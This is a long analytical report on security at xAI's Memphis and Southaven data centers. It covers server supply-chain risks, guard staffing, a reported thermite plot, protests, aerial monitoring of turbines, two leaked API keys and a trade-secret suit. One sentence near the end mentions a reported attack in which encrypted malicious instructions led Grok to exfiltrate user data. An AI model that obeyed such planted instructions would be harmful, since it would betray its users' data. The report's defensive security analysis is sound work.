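The contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, who the Justice Department says is one of the two men on camera, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the third man has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. Two of its directors were leading an internal investigation by April (Gerut, *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest*, 2026), and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. The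 case has since spread to Taiwan, which in August indicted nine people over forged export papers, reportedly including two Supermicro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

The Justice Department's account concerns servers sold to someone else and has no link to Colossus. The alleged motive was to sell more servers, which required the machines to work. No one in the case is accused of altering a server to spy on its buyer.

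The allegations still bear on how far a customer should trust Supermicro's own checks. If they are true, a co-founder and board member deceived the company's compliance team during roughly the period when Supermicro was delivering to Memphis. A foreign intelligence service might try to recruit or blackmail someone in that position who was already dealing secretly with brokers for Chinese customers. Reading the labels on arrival is also a weak check, because someone with a hair dryer can move a serial number sticker from one server to another.

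### What direct purchase changes

Buying directly from Supermicro and Dell removed a cloud company's purchasing staff, technicians and administrators from the supply chain, any of whom could have made a mistake or taken a bribe. xAI could also choose the exact configuration and insist on its own conditions, and it knew where the machines had been since they left the factory. A lab that rents capacity usually has to rely on the cloud company's account of a server's history.

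Buying standard servers also meant giving up some protection. The largest cloud companies design much of their own hardware, and Google, for instance, puts a security chip called Titan in its servers to verify the firmware before the machine starts. Supermicro offers comparable protection on some models, but Ivanov reports that one of Binarly's attacks worked whether or not it was switched on. An advantage of standard products is that anyone can buy and test them, though customers benefit only if they install the resulting fixes. Binarly found these flaws partly because Supermicro sells its boards on the open market, while a flaw in a cloud company's private design may go unnoticed by friendly researchers for years.

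xAI has to do that work at Colossus. Supermicro says the January 2026 updates may need special handling, and some boards have to be updated to an intermediate version first. Across thousands of machines, some updates will fail, and a team in the middle of a training run has a strong incentive to wait. Waiting is sometimes reasonable if the management network is well isolated, but it leaves a known vulnerability unpatched.

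Repairs are a steadier problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips of the same type, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 a day. Not every fault calls for a new part, but a cluster like this needs spare parts for as long as it runs, and each one needs the same checks as the original server. Makers often want failed components back under warranty, but a broken drive may still hold readable data, so a careful operator pays extra to keep and destroy its drives.

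The tour shows only parts of this routine. Kennedy shows pumps that technicians can replace without shutting down a rack, and rack doors that light up red when something needs service. He doesn't cover acceptance tests, firmware updates or the control of spare parts. xAI would be unlikely to explain these in a sponsored film about cooling and speed, so their omission is no evidence that it neglects them.

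Buying servers directly probably made little difference to xAI's exposure to a state that plants hardware in a factory, because cloud companies depend on many of the same chip and board suppliers. It mattered much more for known flaws like those in Supermicro's controllers. A hyperscaler has permanent staff to find and patch such flaws, but xAI was setting up that work while it installed the servers.

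## Guards, threats and outside observers at the Memphis sites

xAI says almost nothing in public about how it guards Colossus. The best evidence comes from job postings dated between 2024 and 2026. Reporters, residents and protesters have also described what happened when they came near the sites.

### Hiring a guard force

On June 24, 2024, two months after construction began, xAI advertised for two people to lead physical security at Colossus 1. xAI's *Security Operations Lead* (2024) describes a job writing security policies, overseeing guards from an outside contractor and handling emergencies. The job also included setting rules for vendors and contractors, "especially during construction cycles", and starting to track the security of deliveries and suppliers. xAI therefore knew about the risks from builders and suppliers before the first rack arrived.

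The other job, xAI's *Security Technology Lead* (2024), covered the cameras, alarms and door controls. The lead would also build up drone detection and ground radar, which picks up people and vehicles moving across open land. Most warehouses and office buildings have neither. xAI wanted both less than three weeks after the project's public announcement, so it seems to have expected threats beyond ordinary theft.

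These job postings appeared only four weeks before training started, which is hardly enough time to hire a manager, let alone get a radar working. xAI may not have had complete written security policies either, since it was looking for someone to "establish" them.

The site may still have had guards in the meantime. Both leads were to report to a security manager, so xAI either had one or was about to hire one, and a guard company can often send people within days. By September 2, when all 100,000 chips were online, xAI had had ten weeks to fill the two jobs, which was enough time to hire people but left them little time to build anything.

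xAI also looked for a manager to build and staff a security operations center in Memphis "from the ground up". The center would serve all of the company's facilities, and the manager would train its operators, write its procedures and call in outside agencies during an emergency. The copy on the job site Teal has a 2024 copyright line but no exact date. The June postings don't mention such a center, which suggests that this one came later in the year, perhaps when Colossus was already running.

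In January 2026 the company was again looking for a manager for a security operations center, this time in Palo Alto, California. xAI's *SOC Manager* (2026) describes a team of employees and contractors and lists developing standard procedures as one of the manager's tasks. It doesn't mention Memphis. The California team may monitor Colossus remotely, or Memphis may have its own center.

### The contractor and its guards

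The clearest evidence of an actual guard force comes from a contractor. SOC is a security company that belongs to Day & Zimmermann, an engineering and defense group from Philadelphia, and it used to guard the American embassy in Baghdad. (Its name is also the usual abbreviation for a security operations center, which makes some of these postings confusing to read.)

On January 7, 2026, SOC advertised for someone to lead what it called the "Xai Security Force". The advertisement, *Director, Security Force Operations* (2026), lists a salary of $166,000 to $271,000 a year. The director manages the contract with xAI, oversees the teams in Memphis and Mississippi, and is responsible for recruiting, vetting and training the guards. SOC asked for at least ten years' experience with a "protective force", the US Department of Energy's term for the guards at its nuclear sites. It may have hoped to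 hire someone from one of those sites.

SOC's posting is stronger evidence than xAI's own postings because it describes a contract SOC already had. By early January 2026, xAI was paying an outside company to guard its sites on both sides of the state line. Neither company seems to have said when the contract began or how many guards it covers. The contract guards that xAI planned to use in June 2024 may have come from a different firm.

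In July 2026 SOC was hiring armed guards for Memphis and Southaven. SOC's *Armed Security Guard* (2026) doesn't name the client, but it is very likely xAI, because the posting has the same Memphis postal code and recruiter as the one for the director. Applicants need two years of armed security work and a state armed guard license, and must pass background and reference checks, a drug test and a medical evaluation. SOC says a security operations center directs the guards, so if the client is xAI, the center the company wanted in 2024 probably exists in some form.

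SOC pays $19 to $23.50 an hour, or about $40,000 to $49,000 a year. The median wage for American guards, most of whom are unarmed, was roughly $18 an hour in 2024, so SOC isn't paying much extra for the license and the experience. Low pay tends to bring high turnover, and new guards are worse at noticing when something is out of place.

It also makes bribery cheaper. RAND's benchmark attackers for SL3 have $1 million to spend, more than 20 years of a guard's wages. What a bribe could get them depends on which doors the guard can open. Someone who checks visitors can let a stranger in, but has no login to the storage that holds the model weights. A careful operator would also limit when guards may enter a server hall alone. SOC's contract presumably sets vetting standards, since the director has to make sure that recruiting and vetting comply with it, but those standards aren't public.

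Nobody outside the company can tell whether xAI installed the drone detection it wanted in 2024 or dropped the idea, perhaps because it was too expensive. Gaps between job postings are also hard to interpret, because companies fill many jobs without advertising them and Musk's companies often lend each other staff.

### The thermite threat

The most serious threat to Colossus in the public record was reported in Ashland City, a small town near Nashville, about 200 miles from Memphis. On February 19, 2025, a friend of Ethan Paul Early, a 25-year-old resident, told the local police that Early was angry with Musk and President Trump and had talked of setting fire to a Musk data center. According to the police affidavit summarized in Fortune's *A 25-year-old man is charged with an act of terrorism* (2025), the friend added that Early planned to use thermite, a mixture that burns at an extremely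 high temperature, and had begun buying the materials.

An officer went to Early's home and asked what he had been thinking of burning down. Early replied that Musk had an "AI factory" in Memphis. He said he no longer planned to burn it down because good friends had talked him out of it. He also said he had become too wrapped up in politics and was ashamed of getting so carried away.

Law&Crime's *'Had to do something'* (2025), which also draws on the affidavit, reports that he admitted buying some of the materials and researching how to make thermite. He said he had thrown the materials away, apparently on February 17, two days before the friend's call. Police arrested him on February 20 and charged him with committing an act of terrorism, and the jail held him on a $500,000 bond.

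The outcome of the case doesn't seem to be public. The reports from February 2025 rely on the affidavit, which gives the police's account, and Early's lawyer didn't respond to reporters at the time. If the affidavit is accurate, Early had given up the plan before the police heard of it. The published parts of the affidavit don't place him near Memphis.

His friends stopped him by talking to him, and one of them then called the police. The guards at Colossus had no part in it, and would have mattered only if everyone around him had kept quiet. It is unknown how closely they watched the site in early 2025, so it is unclear whether they would have caught him.

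Early's reported motive was political and had little to do with AI. Musk was then leading the Trump administration's effort to cut the federal workforce, and that winter and spring people set fire to Tesla cars and showrooms in several states. An Amazon data center of the same size would have attracted much less of this anger. xAI's guards therefore have to plan for people who hate Musk but have no interest in AI.

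Hostility to AI itself has grown since then. The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that studies extremism, found that most of the violent rhetoric in disputes over data centers is aimed at the buildings, though local officials are frequent targets too. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* suggests that this is because people who feel that AI has harmed them often can't tell who is responsible, and a data center gives the technology "a physical address". Colossus is one of the best-known AI data centers.

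Theft is a more ordinary and growing danger. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cites an estimate that thieves had taken more than $100 million of components across the industry since June 2026. There is no public report of a theft, a break-in or a hostile drone at the Memphis sites. xAI could keep a small theft by an employee quiet, but a fire or a missing truckload of servers would be much harder to hide from the police, insurers and the local reporters who follow the company closely.

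### The blockade of May 2026

Protesters have caused the best-documented disruption at Colossus so far. On May 1, 2026, environmental activists blocked an entrance to Colossus 1 to protest against its gas turbines (LaGrone, 2026, *Protesters block entrance to xAI's Memphis data center*). A journalist from MLK50, a nonprofit Memphis newsroom, described the protest from the scene. Seven people lay down on the driveway, wearing respirator masks to protect against tear gas and exhaust. They planned to stay for up to two hours, one for each year xAI had operated in Memphis.

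After about 10 minutes, a large white SUV swerved around the volunteers directing traffic and drove toward the people on the ground. The driver stopped less than 10 feet from them. He said he was an xAI employee arriving for work, and he eventually turned around and left.

Three Memphis police officers then asked the activists to leave. One officer, who had grown up nearby, called the protest "a righteous cause" but said that it kept the police from more serious crimes. Over the next hour the number of officers grew to more than a dozen, including at least two members of a federal task force. When the two hours were up, the activists rose and left, singing. MLK50 mentions no arrests.

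There is no sign that the blockade affected the computers, which can run for hours without anyone driving in. A blockade of several days could affect them, because technicians, spare parts and fire engines all need the road. During this one, the main danger was to the protesters, and it came from an employee who was late for work or impatient.

MLK50 describes what the police and the volunteers did but doesn't mention xAI's guards. If the guards stayed back, they were probably right to, because seven people singing on the ground were no threat to the servers, and a scuffle with armed guards could have killed someone. Other cases will be harder to judge. The Counter Extremism Project warns that analysts, who have weeks to think, struggle to tell legal expressions of anger about AI from violent extremism, and a guard may have to decide in a few seconds.

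### Reporters and neighbors

Guards seem to have been less relaxed about cameras. At the ribbon-cutting for xAI's new data center in Southaven on January 8, 2026, someone who appeared to be on the company's security team walked up to a television reporter and showed her a photograph of herself and her photographer. It had been taken within the previous hour, while the two were filming on a public street near xAI's power plant, about a mile away. Hardiman (2026), in *With Musk’s Mississippi turbines, controversy meets innovation*, writes that the security employee asked if she was the person in the picture, told her not to gather the footage and walked away.

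This was rather good security work. Somebody noticed a camera crew, photographed it, and matched the picture to a person at another site within about an hour. People preparing an attack might also film the plant from the road, so noticing anyone who does is part of the guards' job.

But Americans are generally free to film what they can see from a public street, so the employee could ask the reporter to stop but couldn't order her to. Stopping her also seems unlikely to have protected anything, since she was a journalist covering the company's own event and her footage would have shown what every passing driver sees.

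Krystal Polk's family owns a house across the road from the power plant, on land that her great-great-grandparents bought. She told Scientific American (*The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*) that company representatives have repeatedly stopped members of her family near the property and asked why they were there, especially when she had invited reporters or advocates onto her lawn. She and her children now carry tax records to prove the land is theirs.

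xAI didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment, so only Polk's side is public, and the people who stopped her family may not have been guards. Still, her account fits Hardiman's. Both describe a company that watches the streets around its sites as well as the sites themselves. That can be sensible, since a guard who sees trouble only at the fence sees it late. Its cost falls on people who have every right to be there, and who can't avoid the guards by staying away because they live across the road.

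### What outsiders saw from the air

Polk and her neighbors hear the Southaven plant all day, but trees and a screened fence block most of their view. People had to fly over xAI's sites to find out how many turbines it was running. Competitors had already photographed Colossus 1 from a propeller plane in 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit group of environmental lawyers, did the same in the spring of 2025, and on one flight its photographer used a thermal camera. An ordinary photograph is enough to count the turbines on a site, but a thermal image also shows which ones are hot and therefore running.

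xAI had applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines, but the law center found 35 in operation during its flights, according to Scientific American. The center threatened to sue, and the county health department then approved the permit for 15. One of the center's lawyers said the temporary turbines left Colossus 1 at about the time similar ones began to appear in Mississippi.

Evan Simon, a reporter for the nonprofit news site Floodlight, used the same method at Southaven in late January 2026, but with a rented thermal drone instead of an airplane. He told Gillies in *Inside the reporting* that he first got a federal drone license and checked the airspace rules. He could have flown from the public road outside the plant, but he expected private guards to approach and distract him while he was steering. Polk let him use her backyard. She was eager to see the pictures because she had never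 had a good look at the plant.

Simon showed the images to several experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, before publishing a count of running turbines. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that at least 15 turbines without permits were running at the time. Public records showed that the site had 27 such turbines and that xAI had used at least 18 of them since November. Mississippi's environmental regulator responded that the turbines counted as mobile equipment and needed no air permit for the time being. That position is now in dispute in federal court.

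The number kept rising after the flight:

| Date | Site | Turbines | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Colossus 1 | 35 | Southern Environmental Law Center, from the air |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 27 | xAI |
| Late January 2026 | Southaven | at least 15 running | Floodlight, by thermal drone |
| May 2026 | Southaven | 46 | Mississippi regulators |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 60 | Mississippi regulators |
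| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | Mississippi regulators |

Simon's drone flight is the only one near a Colossus site that anyone has described in detail. He doesn't mention a reaction from xAI, so it is unclear whether the company noticed. Even if it did, it couldn't have done much, since American law treats drones as aircraft and a private company generally may not jam one or shoot it down. A detection system like the one xAI wanted in 2024 is mainly useful for finding the pilot or giving the police an early warning.

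Epoch AI estimates computing capacity partly from satellite and drone images. In an image of Colossus 2 from September 8, 2025, its analysts counted 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of computers, but the turbines across the state line were not yet fully connected. By October 19 the turbines looked ready, and the analysts concluded that the first cluster was running. Months later, SpaceX published a figure of approximately 210 MW for that cluster.

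SpaceX had also told investors that it would later add at least 220,000 processors and more than 400 MW. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site's cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of computers and its power supply about 900 MW. Epoch AI judged that SpaceX had finished the expansion on time.

The two estimates are fairly convincing because they come from different equipment and closely agree, but both measure what the site could run, not what it was running that day. Turbine counts have the same weakness. By July the Southaven plant could generate about 1,775 MW, nearly twice what the computers could use in June. The difference was presumably for cooling, spare capacity, and machines that hadn't arrived yet.

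### What should stay secret

There is a serious case for letting xAI hide more of the site. Much of the cooling and power equipment stands outdoors and would take months to replace, and a saboteur who knows which parts matter most can do more damage. A guard can't tell whether a stranger's photographs of the turbines are for a newspaper or for an attack, and at least one person has already started buying materials to burn the facility down. On this view, screened fences and suspicious guards are small precautions compared with the damage they might prevent.

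xAI has mostly been secretive about things that would give an attacker little help. Early knew that there was an "AI factory" in Memphis, and a count of its turbines would have added nothing to his plan. The neighbors had the best reason to want that count, because the number of turbines largely determines how much exhaust reaches their homes, but they depended on xAI or on volunteers in airplanes to get it.

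Residents also learned late that the plant was coming. Polk told Floodlight that she had no idea until black fences went up across the street. Scientific American reports that a Southaven alderman signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the company revealed the project, so he couldn't have warned her. More than 300 people came to the state's hearing on a permit for xAI's permanent turbines, where every speaker opposed the permit and no one from xAI spoke.

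Officials have also had trouble keeping track of xAI's plans. The head of the Memphis utility told the city council that he learned "at the same time as everyone else" that xAI had paused work on a promised water recycling plant. Mississippi regulators accuse the company of building data centers there without the right permits. *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the regulators were seeking penalties of $25,000 a day and that xAI wanted to settle the allegations together. Regulators normally learn what a company plans to build from its permit applications. If the allegations are true, xAI kept state officials from checking parts of the project in advance, and national security is a weak justification for doing so.

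Accidents are another reason for openness. In November 2026 a Southaven facility spilled 5,000 to 6,000 gallons of propylene glycol, a coolant, and some of it reached a drainage ditch. State officials said the spill posed no risk to residents' health, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center* (Haslam, 2026). The next spill could be more dangerous, and firefighters and people downstream would need to know about it before a company had decided what was too sensitive to tell them.

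A 1986 federal law offers a workable compromise for hazardous chemicals. Companies that store large amounts must report them to state and local emergency planners, and anyone can ask to see the reports, but a company can have the exact storage location withheld from the public. Data centers could follow the same principle. xAI would publish its turbine counts, emissions and spills, and would show inspectors and firefighters the detailed plans of its fuel and cooling systems without putting them online. It could keep its guard numbers, guard schedules and camera coverage secret, since neighbors and air regulators don't need them.

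xAI would lose very little protection under such a rule, and its guards would have less reason to worry about a camera crew on a public street. The guards might also gain some goodwill, which is useful to them in practice. The one known plan to attack Colossus was discovered because someone made a phone call. Residents across from the Southaven plant are well placed to notice a stranger behaving oddly at night, and they would be more likely to call xAI if they didn't feel they had to carry tax records on their own land.

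## The two API keys leaked on GitHub in 2025

In 2025 two people published working API keys for xAI's models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the first key stayed valid for two months. Neither leak has a known connection to the machines in Memphis, but both show how xAI handled its credentials in the year after Colossus opened.

### Fifty-nine days in a public repository

The first key was in a ".env" file, which programmers commonly use to keep passwords and other settings separate from their code. The file is supposed to stay on the programmer's computer, but its owner uploaded it, probably by accident, to a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open and copy.

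The company GitGuardian searches public code for exposed passwords and keys. On March 2, 2025, its automatic scanner found the key and emailed the person who had uploaded it. The address ended in x.ai, xAI's domain, but nobody at GitGuardian noticed. The company sent 2.5 million of these warnings that year, or almost 7,000 a day, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

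The key stayed online for another eight weeks. It isn't known whether the employee read the email. The email may have landed in a spam folder or looked like a scam, since fake warnings about leaked passwords are common.

Around the end of April, Philippe Caturegli, a researcher at the security consultancy Seralys, independently found the key and posted about it on LinkedIn. He tagged GitGuardian, whose staff checked the key and found that it still worked. On April 30, 59 days after the first warning, they decided to write to xAI itself.

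GitGuardian first had to find out where to send its report. Many companies put a standard file called security.txt on their website to tell researchers how to report a flaw. xAI had none, the one on X's website had expired in January 2024, and xAI's security page dealt mostly with protecting users' data. After a few hours GitGuardian settled on safety@x.ai and sent its report at 11 a.m.

xAI answered 12 hours later. It asked GitGuardian to submit the report again through its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws and runs on a platform called HackerOne. GitGuardian didn't want a reward and thought that the detour could cost hours or days. But a few hours after that reply, so probably early on May 1, the repository disappeared and xAI revoked the key. Nobody told GitGuardian.

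### What the first key opened

KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported on May 1 that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a narrower job. GitGuardian published a few of the models' names. "Grok-2-1212" was public, while "grok-2.5V" and "research-grok-2p5v-1018" appeared to be unreleased or still in development. Two others, "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04", looked like private tools for Musk's companies.

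Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told Krebs that xAI seemed to have fine-tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla. In its own write-up, GitGuardian says it can only speculate about the training data. That caution is justified because neither account describes anyone prompting the private models. GitGuardian established which models the key could reach, then stopped and wrote to xAI. A model named after SpaceX may have been trained on confidential engineering documents, or it may have been a version of Grok that answered employees' questions about travel expenses.

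If the training data included confidential documents, a stranger with the key might have extracted parts of them. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, especially those that occurred many times. Extracting documents this way is slow and unreliable, since the attacker can't easily tell whether the model has invented a fact. SpaceX was still a separate company in early 2025, so the secrets at risk may have been SpaceX's rather than xAI's.

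An attacker could also have used the key to collect answers for distillation (training another model to imitate the original). The amount would have depended on the limits xAI had set for the account, which aren't public. At 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a minute, someone could have gathered about 8.5 billion tokens in 59 days. That is plenty for distillation, although such steady traffic from one employee's key ought to have attracted attention.

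Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, suggested to Krebs that an attacker could also alter the model or plant code in the company's software. Nothing published about this key supports that. According to xAI's *Key Information*, an ordinary key can only send requests, and even managing an account's keys requires a separate management key. This documentation is current and written for customers, so an employee's key may have had wider powers in early 2025. But the researchers who examined the key reported only access to models, and Caturegli said there was no indication that it gave access to government or user data.

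### What the first leak proves

For at least 59 days, any stranger who found the key could have used xAI's private models under an employee's account. There is no public evidence that anyone used the key maliciously, got into the computers in Memphis, or copied the model weights, which the key alone would not have allowed. Requests sent with the key may not have gone to Memphis. xAI's *Accounts and Authorization* mentions several "inference clusters", the groups of machines that answer requests, but doesn't give their locations.

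Still, GitGuardian and Caturegli were probably not the only ones to find the key in two months, because criminals run similar scanners. Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025), an entry in the security company's database of such incidents, lists the impact only as responsible disclosure. But the entry cites Krebs's article as its source, so it isn't a separate investigation.

xAI is the only party that could know more, and its records may be incomplete. In xAI's *Security*, a page of answers for customers last updated in May 2026, the company says that it deletes the text of API requests and answers after 30 days. If it followed the same rule for staff accounts in 2025, then by May 1 it could read only what people had sent since the start of April, about half of the exposure. Other logs might still have shown when and from where people used the key. xAI didn't respond to Krebs and doesn't seem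 to have published any findings.

### The second key

On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez uploaded a script called agent.py to GitHub that contained an xAI API key. Elez, then 25, had worked for several of Musk's companies before he joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. His work there gave him access to sensitive databases at several federal agencies. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the leak the next day.

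GitGuardian's scanner again found the key. Caturegli emailed Elez, and the repository disappeared shortly afterwards, but Caturegli told Krebs that the key still worked. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* also reports that it worked the day after the leak. The date xAI revoked the key doesn't seem to be public. The exposure lasted until at least July 14 and may have continued much longer.

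Deleting the repository did not revoke the key, so any copies people had made still worked. Under xAI's current system, a user can disable a key in the account settings within a minute or so. Elez may have been able to do this if he had created the key himself, but if it belonged to a colleague's account, someone at xAI probably had to disable it. It is unclear why a government employee had a key to the company's models.

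Caturegli counted at least 52 models that the key gave access to. CPO Magazine describes them all as in development, but Krebs says only that xAI used them. The newest, "grok-4-0709", dated from July 9 and was the version of Grok 4 that xAI had just released to the public.

The key was able to reach that model four days later. Either somebody had created the key or widened its permissions in those four days, or the key automatically covered every new model xAI added. Automatic coverage seems likelier, because xAI's system offers a "wildcard" setting that provides it.

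Krebs gave two different descriptions of the person who leaked the first key. In May he described a 28-year-old member of xAI's technical staff, but in July he wrote that the key was leaked by "another DOGE employee". CPO Magazine repeats the DOGE label without adding evidence. GitGuardian's record of the x.ai email address supports the May description. Both descriptions could be true, since DOGE recruited people from Musk's companies, but the July article doesn't explain the change. The first leaker was very probably an xAI employee, and a link to DOGE is unconfirmed.

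### Safeguards before and after publication

The surest way to avoid such a leak is to keep keys out of the project folder. A company can store them in a protected service that gives a key to a program only when the program runs. It can also install free software on its programmers' computers that checks every upload and blocks any in which it finds a key. Either measure would probably have prevented both leaks if xAI had applied it on the computers used, though Elez may have been using his own computer or a government one.

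GitHub also runs a scanner. In the simplest case, it warns the owner of the repository when it finds a key. It also has agreements with some companies to send them any of their keys it finds. GitHub (2021) announced such an agreement with OpenAI, which would disable the leaked keys automatically, and said the whole process took a few seconds. GitHub (2024) added Anthropic on similar terms.

With an arrangement like OpenAI's, xAI could have revoked the first key before GitGuardian's email arrived. The lack of one is partly excusable, since xAI had opened its API to the general public only in the autumn of 2024, and OpenAI took about a year after its own launch to join the program.

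GitHub added xAI keys to its secret scanner at around the time of the first leak. *Secret Protection expands default pattern support (May 2025)* (2025), dated May 19, lists them among the new patterns. So by July the scanner should have shown Elez a warning, although none of the reports mentions one. GitHub didn't yet block xAI keys before publication. *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) announced that step on August 5, three weeks after his leak. Each notice also covers dozens of other companies' keys, so the timing doesn't prove that GitHub was reacting to the leaks.

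xAI now says that it takes part in GitHub's program and disables leaked keys when it learns of them. It doesn't say when this began. If the arrangement already existed in July 2025, it failed, because Elez's key was still working a day later.

### Limits on the key itself

A company can also reduce the damage from a leaked key in advance by limiting what the key can do. The most useful limit here would have been on which models the keys could use. An xAI key starts with no permissions, and its creator adds specific models and functions or uses the wildcard to add everything. A small script rarely needs more than one or two models. If the creators of the two leaked keys had chosen only that many, the finders would have seen one or two model names per key instead of 60 and 52.

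In *Create API Key*, a page from the time of Grok-1, xAI already told customers to select only the permissions necessary for the task. At the time, the permissions covered functions, such as chatting with Grok, and it is unclear when xAI added the choice of individual models. The wildcard covers only the models available to a key's "team", so xAI could also have put its private models in separate teams. In both leaks, one key reached dozens of models, which suggests that xAI had not divided them very finely.

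A 30-day expiry limit would have disabled the first key by April 1, well before Caturegli found it. It might have made no difference to Elez's key, which could have been only a few days old when he published it. Current xAI keys can have an expiry date and a cap on requests or tokens per minute, but both are optional.

xAI's customers can't restrict a key to certain internet addresses, according to GitGuardian's *X AI API Key*. This would be a strong protection for employees' keys. If a key works only from the company's own network, a stranger who copies it from GitHub can do nothing with it unless he also gets into that network. It is inconvenient for people who travel or work from home, but companies usually solve that by having them connect through the office.

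After the first key became public, the most serious failure was that nobody acted on the March 2 email. GitGuardian's system warned the employee who had leaked the key, but not the company. If an employee misses such a message or is too embarrassed to report it, the employer may not find out for months. xAI could have reduced this risk by searching GitHub for its keys, which is fairly easy because they all begin with the same letters. It could also have watched for staff keys being used from unfamiliar places.

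### Reporting a leak to xAI

GitGuardian was annoyed by xAI's handling of its report, with some reason. A working key that is public must be revoked at once, while bug bounty programs are designed for flaws that someone has to reproduce and grade first. But the poor contact information caused much less delay than the missed email. Less than a day seems to have passed between the start of GitGuardian's search for an address and the revocation.

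GitGuardian's own choices caused some of that delay. It had found the HackerOne program, which seemed to cover xAI, but avoided it because of bad experiences with similar programs. It may also have chosen the wrong address in safety@x.ai, which xAI's current instructions reserve for problems with its models' behavior, such as users persuading Grok to break its rules. Whoever read the report there may not have been able to revoke the keys.

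xAI has since published a proper contact. The security.txt file that was missing in April 2025 now exists at xAI, and it directs reports to HackerOne or to vulnerabilities@x.ai. The file gives June 7, 2026, as its expiry date, and xAI may or may not have renewed it. SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* lists the same address under the name the business took in October 2026, so the contact was still public this autumn.

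The file lists rewards of $10,000 to $20,000 for the most serious flaws but excludes unverified findings from automated tools. Companies do this because such tools produce many false alarms, but the exclusion would seem to cover an automatic warning like GitGuardian's first email. Someone who finds an xAI key today would do best to say that a person has confirmed the problem.

Publishing a contact address doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (August 2026) described a flaw that was still open after researchers reported it to xAI in June. The comparison with the leaked keys is a little unfair, because revoking a key takes moments, while nobody knows how to remove the weakness behind this flaw, which affects all language models.

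### "It happens" or a broken culture

GitGuardian didn't blame xAI or its developers for the first leak, writing that such leaks happen to every company. It sells software that finds leaked keys, so it has a commercial reason to present the problem as universal, but its figures do suggest that leaks are widespread. It found 1,275,105 leaked keys and passwords for AI services in 2025, 81 percent more than the year before. It also reports about ten xAI keys for every million uploads to GitHub. At that rate, the 1.94 billion public uploads of 2025 would contain around 19,000 xAI keys, including repeats. Nearly all of those presumably belonged to customers and gave no access to anything private.

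Slow revocation is common too. When GitGuardian retested keys and passwords that had been valid in 2022, more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that even a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept a public repository with credentials for powerful government cloud accounts and many internal systems.

Caturegli was much harsher after the second leak. He told Krebs that one leak is a mistake, but repeated leaks are a sign of "deeper negligence and a broken security culture". He may have meant DOGE as much as xAI, because Krebs quotes him right after linking both leaks to DOGE employees. Both keys certainly belonged to xAI, but the first leak's link to a DOGE employee is doubtful.

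Two leaks are too few to judge a company's habits, especially without comparable figures for staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. The first looks like an ordinary mistake that went unnoticed for too long. The second is better evidence for Caturegli's view because it came 73 days after xAI had revoked the first key, when Krebs's article had already made the problem public. xAI could have used that time to replace its broad internal keys with narrow ones, as its own documentation had long advised customers to do. But Elez's key still gave access to dozens of models, and xAI left it working after journalists knew about the leak.

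xAI seems to have improved some of this since. It has published a contact for security reports, and it says that it disables leaked keys through GitHub and limits its staff to the access they need. No third leak of this kind seems to have become public.

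## A trade-secret suit and a coding tool that uploaded users' files

On July 25, 2025, twelve days after the second API key appeared on GitHub, xAI engineer Xuechen Li allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage. A year later, a researcher found that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading users' whole projects to the company. These cases bear on how xAI monitors its staff and handles other people's data.

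### What xAI says Li took

xAI sued Li in a federal court in California on August 28, 2025. Most of this account comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which gives only the company's side. Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train Grok. xAI says his job gave him access to components across its entire "technology stack".

In the summer of 2025 Li sold about $7 million of his xAI shares and received the last of the money on the day of the alleged copying. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. On August 1, his last day, he signed a statement that he had returned all company documents.

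xAI doesn't list the files in the complaint. It calls them "cutting-edge AI technologies" that could save a competitor billions of dollars. It was more specific in a later suit against OpenAI, where it alleged that Li had uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts, according to a law firm's running commentary, Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

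xAI counts model weights among its secrets but doesn't seem to have accused Li of taking any. Without them, a competitor that had the code would still need the data, the chips and months of computing to produce a model.

### Seventeen days to notice

xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. By then 17 days had passed, and Li had been gone for ten. He had allegedly deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. The security software must have kept a record that he didn't or couldn't erase, which is to xAI's credit. Outsiders had to tell the company about both of its leaked keys.

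Still, the software was also supposed to prevent copying, and it evidently didn't. Li remained an employee for a week after the upload. Many companies check the recent downloads of anyone who resigns, and such a check might have caught him before he left. xAI says that his signed statement led it to let him leave "without any further investigation". But xAI was also suing Li for fraud and needed to show that it had relied on his word, so its actual procedure may have been stricter than this suggests.

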